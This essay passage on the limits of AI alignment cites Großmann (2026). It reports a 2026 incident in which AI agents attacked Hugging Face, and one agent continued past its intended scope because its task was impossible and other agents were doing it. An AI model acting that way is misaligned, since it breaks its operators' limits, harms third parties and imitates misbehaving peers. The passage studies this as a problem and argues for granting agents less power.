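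Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that even this would be enough. People disagree about which values an AI system should have, and their values change over time, partly because of the AI systems themselves. Großmann also argues that individually aligned agents can still cause harm together, through competition or feedback, so institutions have to keep managing the risks after any verification.

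He mentions the 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". This agent might well have passed a test of whether it understood its operators' intentions. The failure was in how it acted on that understanding when it couldn't complete its task and other agents were already breaking the rules.

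People can sometimes avoid needing this kind of trust by granting less power. Instead of handing over $10,000, the first fund could let the second choose only from a list of climate projects, with software that blocks any other payment. The second fund's love of clean streets would then make no difference. But the second fund also couldn't respond to a flood, or to any other emergency that the first fund had forgotten to list.
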